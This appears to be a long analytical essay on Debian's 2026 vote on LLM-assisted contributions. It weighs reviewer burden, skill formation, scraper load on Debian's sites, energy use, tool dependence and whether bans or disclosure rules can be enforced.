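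The better reports made the curl team's work harder. In slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg wrote that reports are easy to generate and hard to process, and that good ones take more time than bad ones. The team can dismiss a report of an invented crash once somebody notices that the function it names doesn't exist. If the fault is real, they have to reproduce it, decide whether it endangers users, and fix it. Later that month they received about ten new reports a day for part of a week. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) described all the key maintainers as overloaded and announced that curl would handle less serious reports in public, where more people could help.

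In November, an Anthropic scanning service that curl had signed up for sent the team 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026) reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs at all, and the suggested fix for the last would have created the vulnerability it was meant to remove. Although 41 of the 45 findings led to something worth fixing, Stenberg considered leaving the programme if the findings stayed so trivial.

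Geiger was therefore right that LLMs can exhaust volunteers, but poor quality was not the main problem by the time Debian voted. The comparison with Debian is also limited because maintainers can't responsibly ignore a real vulnerability, whereas Debian can leave a new package in the queue.

The two bans wouldn't have stopped a similar flood of bug reports in Debian either. Geiger's clause didn't list bug reports, and Spreemann would have let people find faults with an LLM and report them in their own words. Handwritten reports would have saved some reading. Stenberg (2026) complained in *ignore the slop* that every report now runs to hundreds of lines, and curl's disclosure policy asks people to explain problems briefly in their own voice. Jackson's rule that people draft their own messages might also have saved some reading in Debian, but somebody would still have had to investigate every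 fault.

Code submissions, which are closer to Debian's packaging work, became a problem at curl later. In January, Stenberg had not yet seen a wave of poor AI-written changes. In his newsletter *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, he reported a steep rise over the previous month or so, and suspected that some contributors didn't understand what their agents had produced. The team responded by limiting each contributor to two open proposed changes, whether or not they used AI.

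### Would the permissive proposals have protected reviewers?

Nussbaum's proposal to allow LLM use under conditions and Haber's neutral text would have moved some of the checking from reviewers to contributors, who would have been expected to understand whatever they submitted.

In the invented example, suppose each newcomer spends one hour generating a package and three hours checking it, and the checking halves the review time to one hour per package. The ten newcomers now submit 20 packages, twice as many as before, and reviewing them all still takes 20 hours.

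This is how the permissive proposals were supposed to work, but it depends on newcomers being willing and able to do those three hours of checking. The reviewer sees only the package, so she must either assume its author checked it and let some careless work through, or spend the full two hours again.

Under both proposals, people should also discuss bulk changes before making them, as Debian already expects before anyone files the same bug against many packages. Under Haber's text, they should also reach consensus.

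These rules suit a Developer who plans to have an agent send patches to 500 packages. Other members can tell her that the change is unnecessary, or ask her to try it on ten packages first. The rules don't help when 500 people each send one patch, because no one person is making changes in bulk. Much of curl's overload came from many people working separately, sometimes running the same tools and finding the same faults. Its limit of two open changes has a similar weakness, although it makes people finish their work before sending more.

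Haber also argued that AI tools save volunteers time that they can spend on work that needs expertise, including review. Ts'o's example of the 61 kernel patches shows that the tools can remove a lot of drudgery. But the person who saves time is usually the submitter, who may use it to write more packages instead of reviewing other people's.

Volunteers also choose what to do partly by what they enjoy. Simon Richter wrote on Debian's voting list that AI takes over the fun parts of coding and leaves him with drudgery. At his job he reviews code for only an hour or two a day. In an earlier reply, Nussbaum had compared programming to building castles from Lego, where some people enjoy fitting the bricks together and others enjoy having a castle. He thought Debian had plenty of useful work that wasn't technically exciting. Each account plausibly describes some volunteers. But if those who enjoy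 the coding itself leave or do less, Debian loses some of the people best able to review work by those who mainly want the result.

Nussbaum suggested using AI for reviewing too. Since mid-October 2026, a program has read each package in Debian's NEW queue and sent its findings to the uploader before a person reviews the package. Between 19 October and 5 November, uploaders withdrew packages 103 times through this system, often to fix a fault it had found. The system moves work from reviewers to uploaders, which is the opposite of what Spreemann feared. It also creates work, because fixing even a small fault this way means uploading the package again, and about a quarter of the withdrawals followed findings the program had rated as minor.

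### Richter's onboarding problem

An experienced Developer might spend three hours helping a beginner with a fix she could make herself in twenty minutes. She does it because the beginner may need less help next time and may eventually maintain packages alone. Richter argued that this effort is wasted when the beginner lets an LLM do the work. At best, he wrote in February, a passing contributor solves a trivial problem with AI and Debian gains no new member. At worst, the contributor only relays messages between the model and the maintainer.

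Richter illustrated the gap in skills with debhelper, Hess's set of packaging commands. Someone can learn to package a simple program with debhelper, to build a package without it, or to maintain debhelper itself. People who stop at the first level always depend on those who maintain the tool. Requiring the second level means teaching skills that people will rarely use, and the third is too much to ask of a newcomer. He thought LLMs opened a similar gap between getting some results and producing reliable work over time.

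Nussbaum replied on Debian's list that the project had plenty of simple tasks and few new contributors, so beginners wouldn't run out of things to do. He also thought LLMs could make harder tasks accessible to them, for example by helping to simplify old code or improve its tests and documentation, and could explain a program to someone new to it.

Some evidence suggests that LLMs let people attempt harder work. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI let them do that they couldn't do before, and 36.9% described work that had been beyond their reach. However, these were professionals reporting on themselves, and finishing a task with a model doesn't show that a person could later do or judge the work without one.

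Richter replied on Debian's list that he expected people who did simple tasks with AI to miss the understanding they needed for harder ones. He wasn't worried about a shortage of simple tasks. He thought companies were already making a mistake by looking only at productivity, and that Debian had even less room for that mistake because "we can't even throw money at failures".

Ts'o disagreed, and compared LLMs to earlier tools that had made some knowledge unnecessary. In his reply on Debian's list, he recalled being among the last MIT undergraduates required to build a computer from individual chips. People were sorry to lose the course, but the graduates he later mentored were no worse at systems programming without it. Compilers had likewise reduced the number of people who learned to write assembly language, the low-level instructions for a processor.

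Ts'o's analogy works for skills that people no longer need. Programmers rarely have to read a compiler's output, because compilers are reliable. But Nussbaum, Bécue and Haber all expected contributors to understand the model's output, which someone who never learned packaging can't do. The analogy would be more persuasive if models were so reliable that nobody had to check their output, but then Debian would also have less need for contributors who pass it on.

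Richter wanted Debian to refuse AI-assisted contributions from newcomers, because he expected them to be larger, harder to review and less informative about the person's skill. He was fairly relaxed about experienced Developers using LLMs if they could do the work themselves and reviewed the generated code thoroughly. He acknowledged that Debian would then need to decide, and justify, who was allowed to use AI.

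Ts'o called this gatekeeping "even more self-defeating" than the loss of future members that Richter wanted to prevent. Newcomers who start with an LLM might still become Developers, but not if Debian turns them away. None of the eight proposals distinguished between newcomers and Developers in this way. Richter seconded Geiger's ban, which was much broader than his own argument required.

### The skill-formation study

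Nussbaum cited an experiment by researchers connected with Anthropic, a connection he pointed out, to show that AI's effect on learning depends on how people use it. Anthropic's interest gives little reason to distrust the result, because the result was unflattering to AI tools.

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 people who had used Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. A random half got a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone could use web search and the written instructions. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks and were told to work as fast as possible. They then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

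The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, or about 15% of the 27 points available. Shen and Tamkin, however, give the difference as 17%, and Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and one at least that large would occur by chance alone in about one in a hundred such experiments. It was widest on questions about debugging. The people without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group, and the researchers think they learned from fixing them.

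The AI group wasn't significantly faster overall, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without AI did not. Some AI users saved time by pasting in code the model wrote, while others spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

The researchers then watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
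|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

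The last three groups did about as well as the people without AI, or better, which supports Nussbaum. But these groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own way of working. Asking questions may have helped them learn, or people who were already more curious or capable may have asked more questions.

To a reviewer who saw only the code, the two people who generated code and then studied it would also have looked much like the four who only generated it. In a related objection, Richter replied to Nussbaum that the researchers could measure understanding because they had a quiz and a controlled setting, and that Debian would struggle to reproduce either when it admits new members. The pilot experiments support his objection. On one recruitment platform, 35% of the people whom Shen and Tamkin had assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after explicit warnings.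 The researchers had to switch platforms and record participants' screens.

The experiment is weaker evidence of whether somebody becomes a good Debian maintainer after two years. It covered one library and about an hour of work. Most participants had at least four years of programming experience, and they had no job or project that depended on learning Trio. Shen and Tamkin expected AI agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant, because agents leave people even less to do, but they didn't test any. They also didn't compare AI with help from a person, which is what a Debian mentor offers.

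### What mentors have seen since

Later research has mostly found the same. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes learning experiments in which AI improved people's immediate performance but left their unaided ability unchanged or worse. The effects varied greatly with how people used it. The paper also cautions that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is weakening learning at scale.

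The closest study to Debian's situation, *Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026), is about Google Summer of Code, which pays newcomers a stipend to work on open-source projects under a mentor. It draws on 194 replies on the mentors' private mailing list and interviews with 15 mentors and administrators in June and July 2026. Mentors said applications and first contributions had become weaker evidence of ability. One had accepted somebody whose proposal looked correct, then discovered that the person couldn't use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and got an AI-generated answer.

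Mentors were spending more of their time checking work and enforcing rules, and one organisation had left the programme because it couldn't cope. Mentors also found benefits. Some used AI to prepare introductory material, and newcomers could get quick feedback on simple mistakes before a mentor looked at their code.

Three of the researchers work at Google, which runs the programme. The researchers interviewed no newcomers, so the study's findings about learning are the mentors' impressions. Mentors with complaints may also have been more likely to write to the list. Still, the interviews document both effects that Geiger predicted, in a setting where people volunteer to train beginners.

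The same study gives less support to Geiger's remedy. Xing and colleagues favour rules about whether contributors understand their work over rules about who or what wrote it. A mentor can rarely prove that code came from an LLM, but she can ask why the contributor chose a particular approach and how he tested it. If he can't answer, she has a reason to refuse the work, and if he can partly answer, she can teach him the rest. This supports the requirement Nussbaum and Bécue proposed, that contributors understand and explain their submissions.

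Checking applicants still takes time. Because contributors can have an LLM answer written questions, some mentors had turned to live interviews in which applicants wrote code while sharing their screens. These interviews take longer than reading an email, and a Debian Developer who maintains twenty packages may not have the time.

Supervised tests may nonetheless be good at distinguishing people who learn from those who only relay an LLM's output. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025 and matched them to the entrants of two international contests whose supervised rounds forbid AI. The patterns were consistent with the contests admitting people who used AI alongside practice and excluding those who used it instead of practising. The study was observational, and contest puzzles are unlike packaging, but the finding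 suggests that Debian could let newcomers use LLMs for everyday contributions and still test applicants without LLMs before making them Developers. Richter's message indicates that applicants already face questions about low-level packaging that they may never need in practice.

### Who would leave, and who would never join?

Hertzog expected LLMs to help part of the next generation learn computing and even Debian packaging, so he thought that refusing LLMs completely would make it harder to attract these people. He also wrote that Debian would probably lose some existing members if it banned LLM use and others if it accepted it.

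He gave no numbers for either group. About the second group, Joey Hess wrote that he would soon be leaving over LLMs if he were still a member. But people don't always do what they say they will during an argument, and there is no record of newcomers who never apply because of a policy.

The decision would also affect which kinds of work lose people. With a ban, Debian could lose beginners who would have learned with an LLM's help, and Developers who use one to keep up with their packages. If it accepts LLM use, it could lose reviewers. A few experienced reviewers are hard to replace with a larger number of beginners, whose own work needs review.

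Hertzog hoped maintainers could refuse LLM-assisted work in their own packages, so that Debian could keep both groups. This would also address much of Spreemann's complaint about unequal burdens, since reviewers would decide whether to take on the work. Newcomers who use LLMs would need to find out which teams accept LLM-written patches before starting.

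## Should climate damage and AI companies' conduct decide the question?

In February, Matthew Vernon replied to Nussbaum's draft on Debian's voting list that the companies behind generative AI behave unethically and are trying to make everyone else complicit. He wanted Debian to take a clear stand against using their products and to encourage other free software projects to do the same. Making LLM-written patches easier to review might persuade a maintainer who refuses them because they take too long to review, but it would not address Vernon's objection.

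Vernon mainly accused these companies of damaging shared resources. Their scrapers, programs that copy web pages in bulk for training data, overload other people's websites. Their chatbots answer questions that people used to take to those sites, so the sites lose visitors who might have joined their communities. He offered no figures for the lost visitors, but Debian's administrators have described the overload in detail.

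### What scrapers did to Debian's sites

In Debian's published text of the ban, Geiger compared the scraping to a permanent denial-of-service attack, which makes a site unusable by flooding it with requests. He wrote that parts of Debian's infrastructure had become unreachable.

Philipp Kern (2026) explained how scrapers overload Debian's web services in *What is happening with this "connection verification"?*. Many of these services are simple programs that weren't designed for heavy traffic. A web server can handle only so many requests at once, so when scrapers take up all its capacity, everyone else has to wait. The bug tracker makes this worse by starting a new process for every request. Some pages, such as those showing who last changed each line of a file, also take a lot of computing to produce.

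The administrators responded by putting a check in front of more and more sites. A visitor's browser must complete a small JavaScript calculation before it can load the page. Kern noticed that scrapers generally don't run JavaScript, so the calculation itself was probably unnecessary. Search engines don't run JavaScript either, so Debian now exempts crawlers that obey robots.txt, the file where a site's owner states what automated visitors may copy.

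These defences also inconvenienced people. Jackson, who later wrote the call to reject LLMs, complained on a Debian mailing list in December 2025 that he could no longer look up a package without enabling JavaScript and cookies. Antonio Terceiro, who works on Debian's automated testing service, wrote in that month's Freexian report on Debian work that people now had to log in to see most test results. He admitted that earlier versions of the service's firewall had blocked real contributors. One of them learned that a filter was blocking Windows, macOS and iOS users from Debian's test site.

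In January, someone who was learning Debian was blocked from the project's wiki. Steve McIntyre, a wiki administrator, unblocked him and explained on Debian's list that the administrators had first blocked whole sections of the internet to stop scrapers. He said the scrapers had then begun using botnets, networks of other people's computers, to send requests from home connections around the world. In another message to Debian's users, McIntyre said the scrapers also ignored robots.txt. Other projects had the same problem. Ryabitsev, who administers the Linux kernel's servers, announced checks against scrapers there and said he was following many others.

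Mahinovs dismissed this part of Geiger's case, writing that the load from AI was no different from that of a badly configured Perl script. Kern's account partly supports him, because one improvement was enough for the package search site to handle the load. But a badly configured script doesn't move to thousands of home connections after an administrator blocks it, so if McIntyre is right about the botnets, somebody was deliberately evading the blocks.

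It is harder to say who was responsible. Kern and Terceiro don't name any company, and the use of home connections hides who ordered the traffic. The administrators' accounts are good evidence that people collecting data, probably for AI, harmed Debian, but they don't establish that the maker of a particular packager's coding tool was among them.

The administrators who dealt with the scrapers also drew different conclusions about LLM use. Kern seconded Nussbaum's conditional permission, while McIntyre seconded both Spreemann's ban on LLM output and Levsen's climate statement.

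### Does using the tools make Debian complicit?

Geiger conceded that an individual LLM session doesn't overload anyone's website. He objected that the tools exist only because companies behaved unethically, so people who use them benefit from that behavior. Vernon was more concerned that using the tools would help the companies continue it.

Paying customers help AI companies by bringing in revenue, and even users on free plans, who may cost a company money, add to the user numbers it can show investors. Debian's approval could be worth more to these companies than its members' subscriptions, because the project is known for its strictness about software freedom. Mahinovs told Debian's members in February that AI companies would "love" the publicity of giving Developers free access. He meant this as a reason to allow the tools, but it supports Vernon's suspicion that the companies would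 gain from Debian's acceptance.

Richter called it hypocritical for Debian to protect its bug tracker from scrapers, which also makes AI tools less effective, while accepting AI-assisted contributions. This objection is weak because the administrators exempt well-behaved crawlers, so their defences target how a program behaves rather than AI as such. A Developer whose tool reads one bug report isn't doing what the scrapers did.

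Jackson's list of harms in Proposal C was much longer than Vernon's. It included the exploitation of authors, false information, dangers to users' mental health, fraud, an economic bubble, and ownership by "horrible people and companies". Mahinovs objected that Jackson gave no sources, that using an LLM doesn't always involve fraud, and that many models have owners who don't fit that description. He also pointed out that Jackson's phrase might cover Google, a long-standing sponsor of Debian.

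Many of the harms on Jackson's list come from particular uses of LLMs, and he had not written that every use involves fraud. A packager who asks a model to correct a build file doesn't defraud anyone or endanger anyone's mental health. Such harms might still be a reason to boycott a company that ignores them, as Vernon believed, but they are a poor reason to treat all models alike, including ones the company had no part in.

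The effect on hardware prices, which both Vernon and Jackson mentioned, is different because it depends on total demand. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, describes a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, it expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Every user adds a little to the demand for hardware and electricity, whatever they use the model for.

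### How much energy do LLMs use?

Levsen called climate damage a "deal-breaker" in Proposal H. He could not understand how anyone who agreed that global LLM use accelerates the destruction of the planet could feel differently.

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA. That was about 1.7% of the world total of 28,600 TWh given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The 485 TWh covers everything data centres do, including web hosting and video. But their consumption rose by 17% that year, while the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* puts growth in total electricity demand at 3%. Consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by 50%.

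The agency expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity. It projects that their emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035, or about 2% of emissions from electricity generation that year. Some American developers can't get grid connections quickly enough and plan to burn natural gas on site.

Levsen was therefore right about the direction, though "destruction" is a strong word for a few per cent of one sector's emissions. Mahinovs had accused Geiger of trusting startups' ambitions and assuming exponential growth. That is a fair warning about forecasts, and the IEA agrees that companies won't complete all their planned projects, but the growth in 2025 had already happened.

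The IEA estimates, however, that a single simple text query typically uses less electricity than a television does in the same time. Replacing every conventional internet search with such a query would use less than 4 TWh a year. The energy needed for a given task has also been falling at least tenfold each year.

Coding agents use much more energy than chatbots because they call the model repeatedly as they read files, make changes and run tests. The IEA estimates that agentic and other demanding tasks use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text generation. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared ways of using LLMs for developers' tasks. In one task, extracting structured information from program logs, the multi-agent version used at least 24 times as much electricity as the version without agents on each of three machines.

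The amount of text an agent processes is not enough to determine how much energy it uses. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) found that 94.8% of the tokens (small pieces of text) in agents' work were earlier material that the system had stored and read again. Reading stored material takes some computing, though less than processing new text. The amount of material grew 5.3-fold over a whole session but only 1.4-fold within a task, so a packager could probably save energy by starting a new session for each package.

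Estimates of water use are even less certain. In February, Ts'o wrote on Debian's voting list that one widely repeated estimate was a 16-ounce bottle per query, while others were 45 millilitres or 0.26 millilitres. The highest is more than 1,800 times the lowest. He attributed much of the gap to how people count the water used to train a model. He said this water is used only once, so the amount per query shrinks as more people use the model. That is true of any one model, but companies keep training new ones, which uses more water.

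### What could Debian's refusal change?

If every one of the 1,045 Developers used 10 kilowatt-hours a day running coding agents, roughly what a European household consumes, they would together use about 3.8 million kilowatt-hours a year. That is about 1/127,000 of the electricity data centres used in 2025. The 10 kilowatt-hour figure is invented and probably too high. With ten times as many contributors, the share would still be below 1/10,000.

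A ban would save less than that, because many Developers would still use LLMs in their jobs, as would upstream projects. Ts'o argued that if companies are going to train the models anyway, a person who avoids using them saves only a trivial amount of water. It is reasonable to assume that training would continue if one person or project stopped using LLMs, but not if everyone did. The IEA notes that the pace of data centre construction depends partly on what investors expect to earn, so a large enough fall in demand would affect how many companies build.

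The climate case for a refusal by Debian therefore depends mostly on whether others would follow. Hertzog doubted they would. He thought Debian's statements had a negligible effect on policy-makers, and he couldn't see how raising climate change in one would help. But he also wrote that he would make LLMs disappear if he had a magic wand, because he thinks the AI race currently does more harm than good. If he were a legislator, he would require the owners of new data centres to build enough renewable power to supply them, forbid scraping for training data, and make companies document what they had trained on.

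He is probably right about governments, but Vernon was addressing other free software projects, which do read each other's policies. Gentoo's ban, for example, helped put the question on Debian's agenda, although few Debian members wanted to copy it at first.

Levsen's reply doesn't depend on influence. He complained that people usually answered the climate argument by saying that other activities were also bad, or worse. If others won't stop, he wrote, "isn't that even more reason to compensate for their irresponsible actions?"

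Ts'o had made that kind of comparison in February, when he mentioned the thousands of litres of water that go into a pair of jeans and joked that Debian should ban the software of maintainers who fly to conferences. Andrey Rahmatullin quoted him in a reply and added that Debian and other projects use more and more computing power for automated tests.

Levsen is right that a larger harm elsewhere doesn't excuse a smaller one. But the comparisons are also a way to check whether Debian treats similar harms alike. If no benefit can outweigh climate damage, Debian would have to give up its test machines and conference flights as well. If Debian may keep those because they are useful, it has to weigh the usefulness of LLMs too. Levsen himself didn't apply the stricter standard fully, since his text leaves people free to use LLMs.

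Mahinovs asked why Debian should treat AI differently when it doesn't require contributors to use sustainable electricity for any other work. He thought Debian should have a sustainability policy for data centres whether or not it used AI, and he would have liked guidance on choosing less harmful AI services. One answer is that AI is growing unusually fast and many contributors haven't come to rely on it yet, so giving it up would be easier now than later. Still, his general policy fits the climate objection better than a ban on LLMs does, because it would cover a test server running on coal power without restricting a small model running on solar power.

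Wouter Verhelst, who blogs at grep.be, called the current situation "disastrous" because of the scraping, the disregard for licences, and the energy and cooling that data centres need. But he didn't think any of these problems were inherent in building or running an LLM, and he wanted Debian's statement to allow for improvement. He found Levsen's proposal closest to his own view, and criticised Geiger's ban for also covering future models without these problems.

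The IEA's figures support Verhelst on energy per task, which is falling quickly, but use has so far grown fast enough that total energy consumption has still risen. On training data, at least one critic of LLMs in Debian, Andrea Pappacoda, was already working on a free language model as an alternative. Pappacoda, who later seconded Jackson's proposal, told Debian's voting list that people objected to the consequences of creating the technology, not to having help from a tool. Pappacoda would have been uncomfortable with a ban on all LLMs.

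If the objection is to how companies build and run today's models, Debian has good reason to criticise those companies and steer contributors away from the worst of them. Hertzog suggested something similar two days before voting closed, though he wasn't sure any good providers existed. The objection is a weaker reason for a permanent ban that would treat a carefully made model like any other.

### The BitKeeper comparison

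An AI company that stopped scraping and ran on clean power could still control a tool that Debian's members had come to need. Nussbaum acknowledged this problem to them in February and compared it to the Linux kernel's use of BitKeeper.

BitKeeper was a proprietary program for tracking changes to source code. Linus Torvalds began using it for the Linux kernel in 2002. Its owner, BitMover, let kernel developers use it for free, but the licence forbade them to work on competing tools. Many free software developers objected to relying on it. In 2005, BitMover withdrew the free version after the programmer Andrew Tridgell worked out how to communicate with BitKeeper's servers without BitMover's software. Torvalds wrote a free replacement, Git, within weeks.

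Nussbaum himself noted that the choice of BitKeeper imposed it on other contributors, whereas a packager who uses an LLM doesn't oblige anyone else to use one. The files she produces are also ordinary text, so they stay readable and editable if the AI company closes.

An LLM would be harder to replace, though. Torvalds could write the first version of Git almost alone, but no volunteer could train a leading LLM in a few weeks. Debian could also come to depend on LLMs without any rule requiring their use. If members used agents to take on twice as many packages, they might be unable to maintain them all by hand when the service ended. Hess feared this kind of dependence.

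Richter thought the problem had no solution. He argued on Debian's list that AI coding assistants "cannot be free software" because the program on the user's machine is only a front end to an online service, which nobody else could reproduce even with its server code. He compared them to a computer locked to run only approved programs. He thought Debian shouldn't endorse such technology, even by using its output.

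Nussbaum's answer was to use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In a message to Debian's members, he gave the example of Mistral's Vibe agent with its Devstral 2 model. People with enough computing power could run such a model themselves, and an organisation friendly to free software could run it for others. Open-weight models address the danger that BitKeeper illustrates, because a company can't withdraw a model that others have already downloaded.

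Richter was therefore wrong to describe every coding assistant as a front end to a proprietary service. But Nussbaum agreed that no fully free alternative existed, because people can run an open-weight model but can't rebuild it from its training data. Vernon's complaint also applies to open-weight models if their makers scraped that data in the same way.

Nussbaum doubted that Debian could draw a clear line against proprietary help. He asked whether Debian should also ignore vulnerability reports from proprietary security tools, or object when a contributor uses a non-free text editor. The security example is a good one because Debian can check a reported fault without having the tool that found it, and can check a patch the same way. The text editor is less like an LLM service, since someone who loses an editor can switch to another and continue the same work.

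### Who would pay for the tools?

Richter also expected that accepting AI-assisted work would discourage contributors who couldn't afford AI services. Nussbaum agreed, but wrote on Debian's list that this wasn't really an issue at the time, because enough companies offered free access with limits that suited a typical volunteer. He added that this might change.

Vernon doubted that many AI systems were profitable yet, and suspected that companies were encouraging people to rely on them so that customers would be stuck when prices rose. A contributor without a subscription could still write packages by hand under any of the eight proposals, but would be at a disadvantage mainly if other members came to expect as much work as people produce with paid agents.

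Mahinovs suggested asking AI companies to give Debian Developers upgraded plans. He was sure that several would agree, and thought Google could easily upgrade a couple of thousand accounts. Debian already accepts free hosting and computing capacity, and he argued on the Debian list that donated plans could help members who have limited access to AI tools. He wanted an explicit policy allowing AI-assisted work because it would make such support easier to get and use.

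Debian can move to another host if a donor withdraws a server, and it could probably change AI providers too, as long as several still offered free access. If all the providers raised prices together, Debian's members would be in the position of the kernel developers in 2005, who had also been using a company's product for free. Donated plans would also go to Developers and others with upload rights, whom Debian can identify, and wouldn't help a newcomer who has yet to send a first patch.

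## Could a ban or a disclosure rule be enforced?

Debian's volunteers work on their own computers, where nobody else can see which tools they use. Bécue thought this was a reason not to ban LLMs. In Proposal D, the guidelines, he called a ban "counter-productive and unenforceable", although he had also seconded a proposal for one. Levsen conceded in Proposal H, the climate statement, that LLM use can be "hard if not impossible to detect".

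Geiger expected the objection that a ban couldn't be enforced. In the published text of Proposal A, the ban, he answered that it was a statement of intent and that "we trust this community to adhere to it in good faith". He proposed no checks or penalties. Under Jackson's Proposal C, the call to reject LLMs, violations "should result in swift and proportionate disciplinary action". Spreemann didn't mention enforcement in Proposal G, the ban on LLM output, but did remind people who consult AI tools that they must still follow the DFSG and the Social Contract. Mahinovs suspected that this reminder was a threat of expulsion, though members already have that duty.

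### Can anyone detect LLM-written code?

Researchers have built programs to detect AI-written material, but their results on code are mixed. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) tested seven detectors on code samples. The detectors were designed for ordinary text and performed poorly because code is structured differently.

Detectors made for code can do better. *From Tokens to Files* (2026) describes one that judges lines, blocks and whole files. The researchers ran it on human-written code from before AI assistance became common, so everything it flagged was a false positive. It flagged 9 to 10% of blocks and 17% of lines. The rate for whole files was roughly ten times lower, but a patch to a Debian package often changes only a few lines of an existing file, so the rates for blocks and lines are more relevant.

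Suppose Debian receives 1,000 patches, each one block long, and an LLM wrote 100 of them. A detector that catches 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 900 would flag 170 patches, 90 of them wrongly. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would flag 89 patches, nine of them wrongly. Nine is far fewer, but still too many if the penalty is disciplinary action against a volunteer.

Contributors couldn't easily fool this detector by reformatting the code. When the researchers removed all differences in formatting, its score fell by only 3.5 points on a scale where 100 means perfect separation of human and machine code and 50 means guessing. But *AICD Bench* (2026) warns that most published results are optimistic because researchers test detectors on code similar to their training data. In practice, detectors also have to handle new or otherwise unfamiliar models, unfamiliar programming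 languages, code written jointly by a person and a model, and deliberately disguised code.

LLM use would probably be even harder to detect in Debian's packaging, because much of it consists of short files in fixed formats, where a careful person and a model might write identical lines.

Some projects reject contributions on suspicion alone. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a survey of 281 AI policies in popular open-source projects, quotes one under which "PRs will be rejected if there is suspicion of undisclosed AI usage". (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.) This rule is easy to apply, but innocent contributors have no obvious way to prove their innocence.

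### Would people obey a ban that nobody polices?

Whitton had already argued in February that members should vote on what they found acceptable even if Debian couldn't detect violations. Debian relies on other promises it can't check, such as a contributor's word that she didn't copy her patch. It would be odd to drop the rule against copying because most violations go unnoticed.

Bécue's own proposal would forbid contributors to send sensitive or private project data to cloud-based AI services. Debian cannot see what a Developer pastes into a chatbot, just as it cannot see who wrote her patch. If a ban on LLM-assisted contributions is useless because nobody can police it, then this rule is useless for the same reason.

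However, members broadly agree that an unpublished security hole should stay secret, and anyone who leaks one can see the harm it might do. They don't agree about LLMs, and more voters ranked the ban below "None of the above" than above it. A member who thinks a rule is wrong, sees no harm in breaking it and has almost no chance of being caught has little reason to obey it. Geiger's appeal to good faith would probably have worked on many Developers, because they take the Social Contract seriously, but it would have worked less well on those already using LLMs every day.

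An unenforced ban also burdens honest people most. Benencia, who wrote publicly in July about packaging with an LLM's help, would have had to stop using it or stop mentioning it, while others could have kept using LLMs without saying so. Debian would then have known less about where LLM-written code was than it does without a ban, because labelling a contribution would have meant admitting a violation.

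Debian can more easily enforce rules about conduct that others can see. In the 2024 discussion, Allbery wrote to Debian's members that nobody should "deluge their fellow project members in low-quality garbage", and that the project could already complain and ask people to stop. A reviewer can also turn down a patch that its contributor can't explain. But someone who had an LLM write the patch and then studied it thoroughly would pass that test despite breaking Geiger's ban.

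### Who would Jackson's rules have punished?

Under Jackson's disciplinary rule, moderators could fairly easily have dealt with anyone who submitted openly labelled LLM work to a maintainer who had refused it. To catch hidden LLM use or an LLM-written message, they would usually have needed a confession or an obvious slip, such as a chatbot's opening sentence left in an email.

Mahinovs guessed that Jackson required disclosure "to ban you more efficiently". This is unfair for code, because a packager who submitted an LLM-written patch would have broken a rule only by hiding the LLM's use, unless the maintainer had banned such patches. Mahinovs has a point about messages. A person who disclosed that an LLM had drafted her bug report would have been admitting that she had broken a different rule, so she would have had a strong incentive to say nothing.

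Jackson asked for proportionate action and allowed exceptions for messages, but moderators would still have had to decide which accusations to believe. A dispute over whether a member's email sounds like a chatbot could do a lot of damage in a project already divided over LLMs.

### "Must", "should" and "encourage"

Six of the proposals mention disclosure:

| Proposal | Wording | When it applies |
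|---|---|---|
| C, the call to reject LLMs | "must be disclosed" | Any use for Debian work |
| B, the conditional permission | "should disclose" | A tool generated a significant portion or gave substantial help |
| D, the guidelines | "should be marked" | Any AI-assisted work, with contributors judging minor cases |
| E, the neutral text | Encouraged, expressly not required | AI-assisted contributions |
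| F, the cautious text | Encouraged as a courtesy, expressly not required | "Where appropriate" |
| H, the climate statement | "we appreciate the disclosure" | LLM use |

Geiger and Spreemann proposed no disclosure rules because they wanted to keep LLM-generated material out of Debian. Spreemann would have let people consult a model without disclosing it.

Nussbaum's AI-assisted comparison of the ballot options, *Debian General Resolution*, lists disclosure as "Required" under both his own proposal and Bécue's, though both proposals use only "should" for disclosure. Both use "must" elsewhere, in Bécue's case for the rule that AI-assisted work comply with the DFSG.

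The table is defensible in Nussbaum's case. He would have allowed AI-assisted work "provided the following conditions are met", and disclosure was one of them, so a contributor who ignored it would arguably have had no permission to submit the work. Bécue's text has no such clause.

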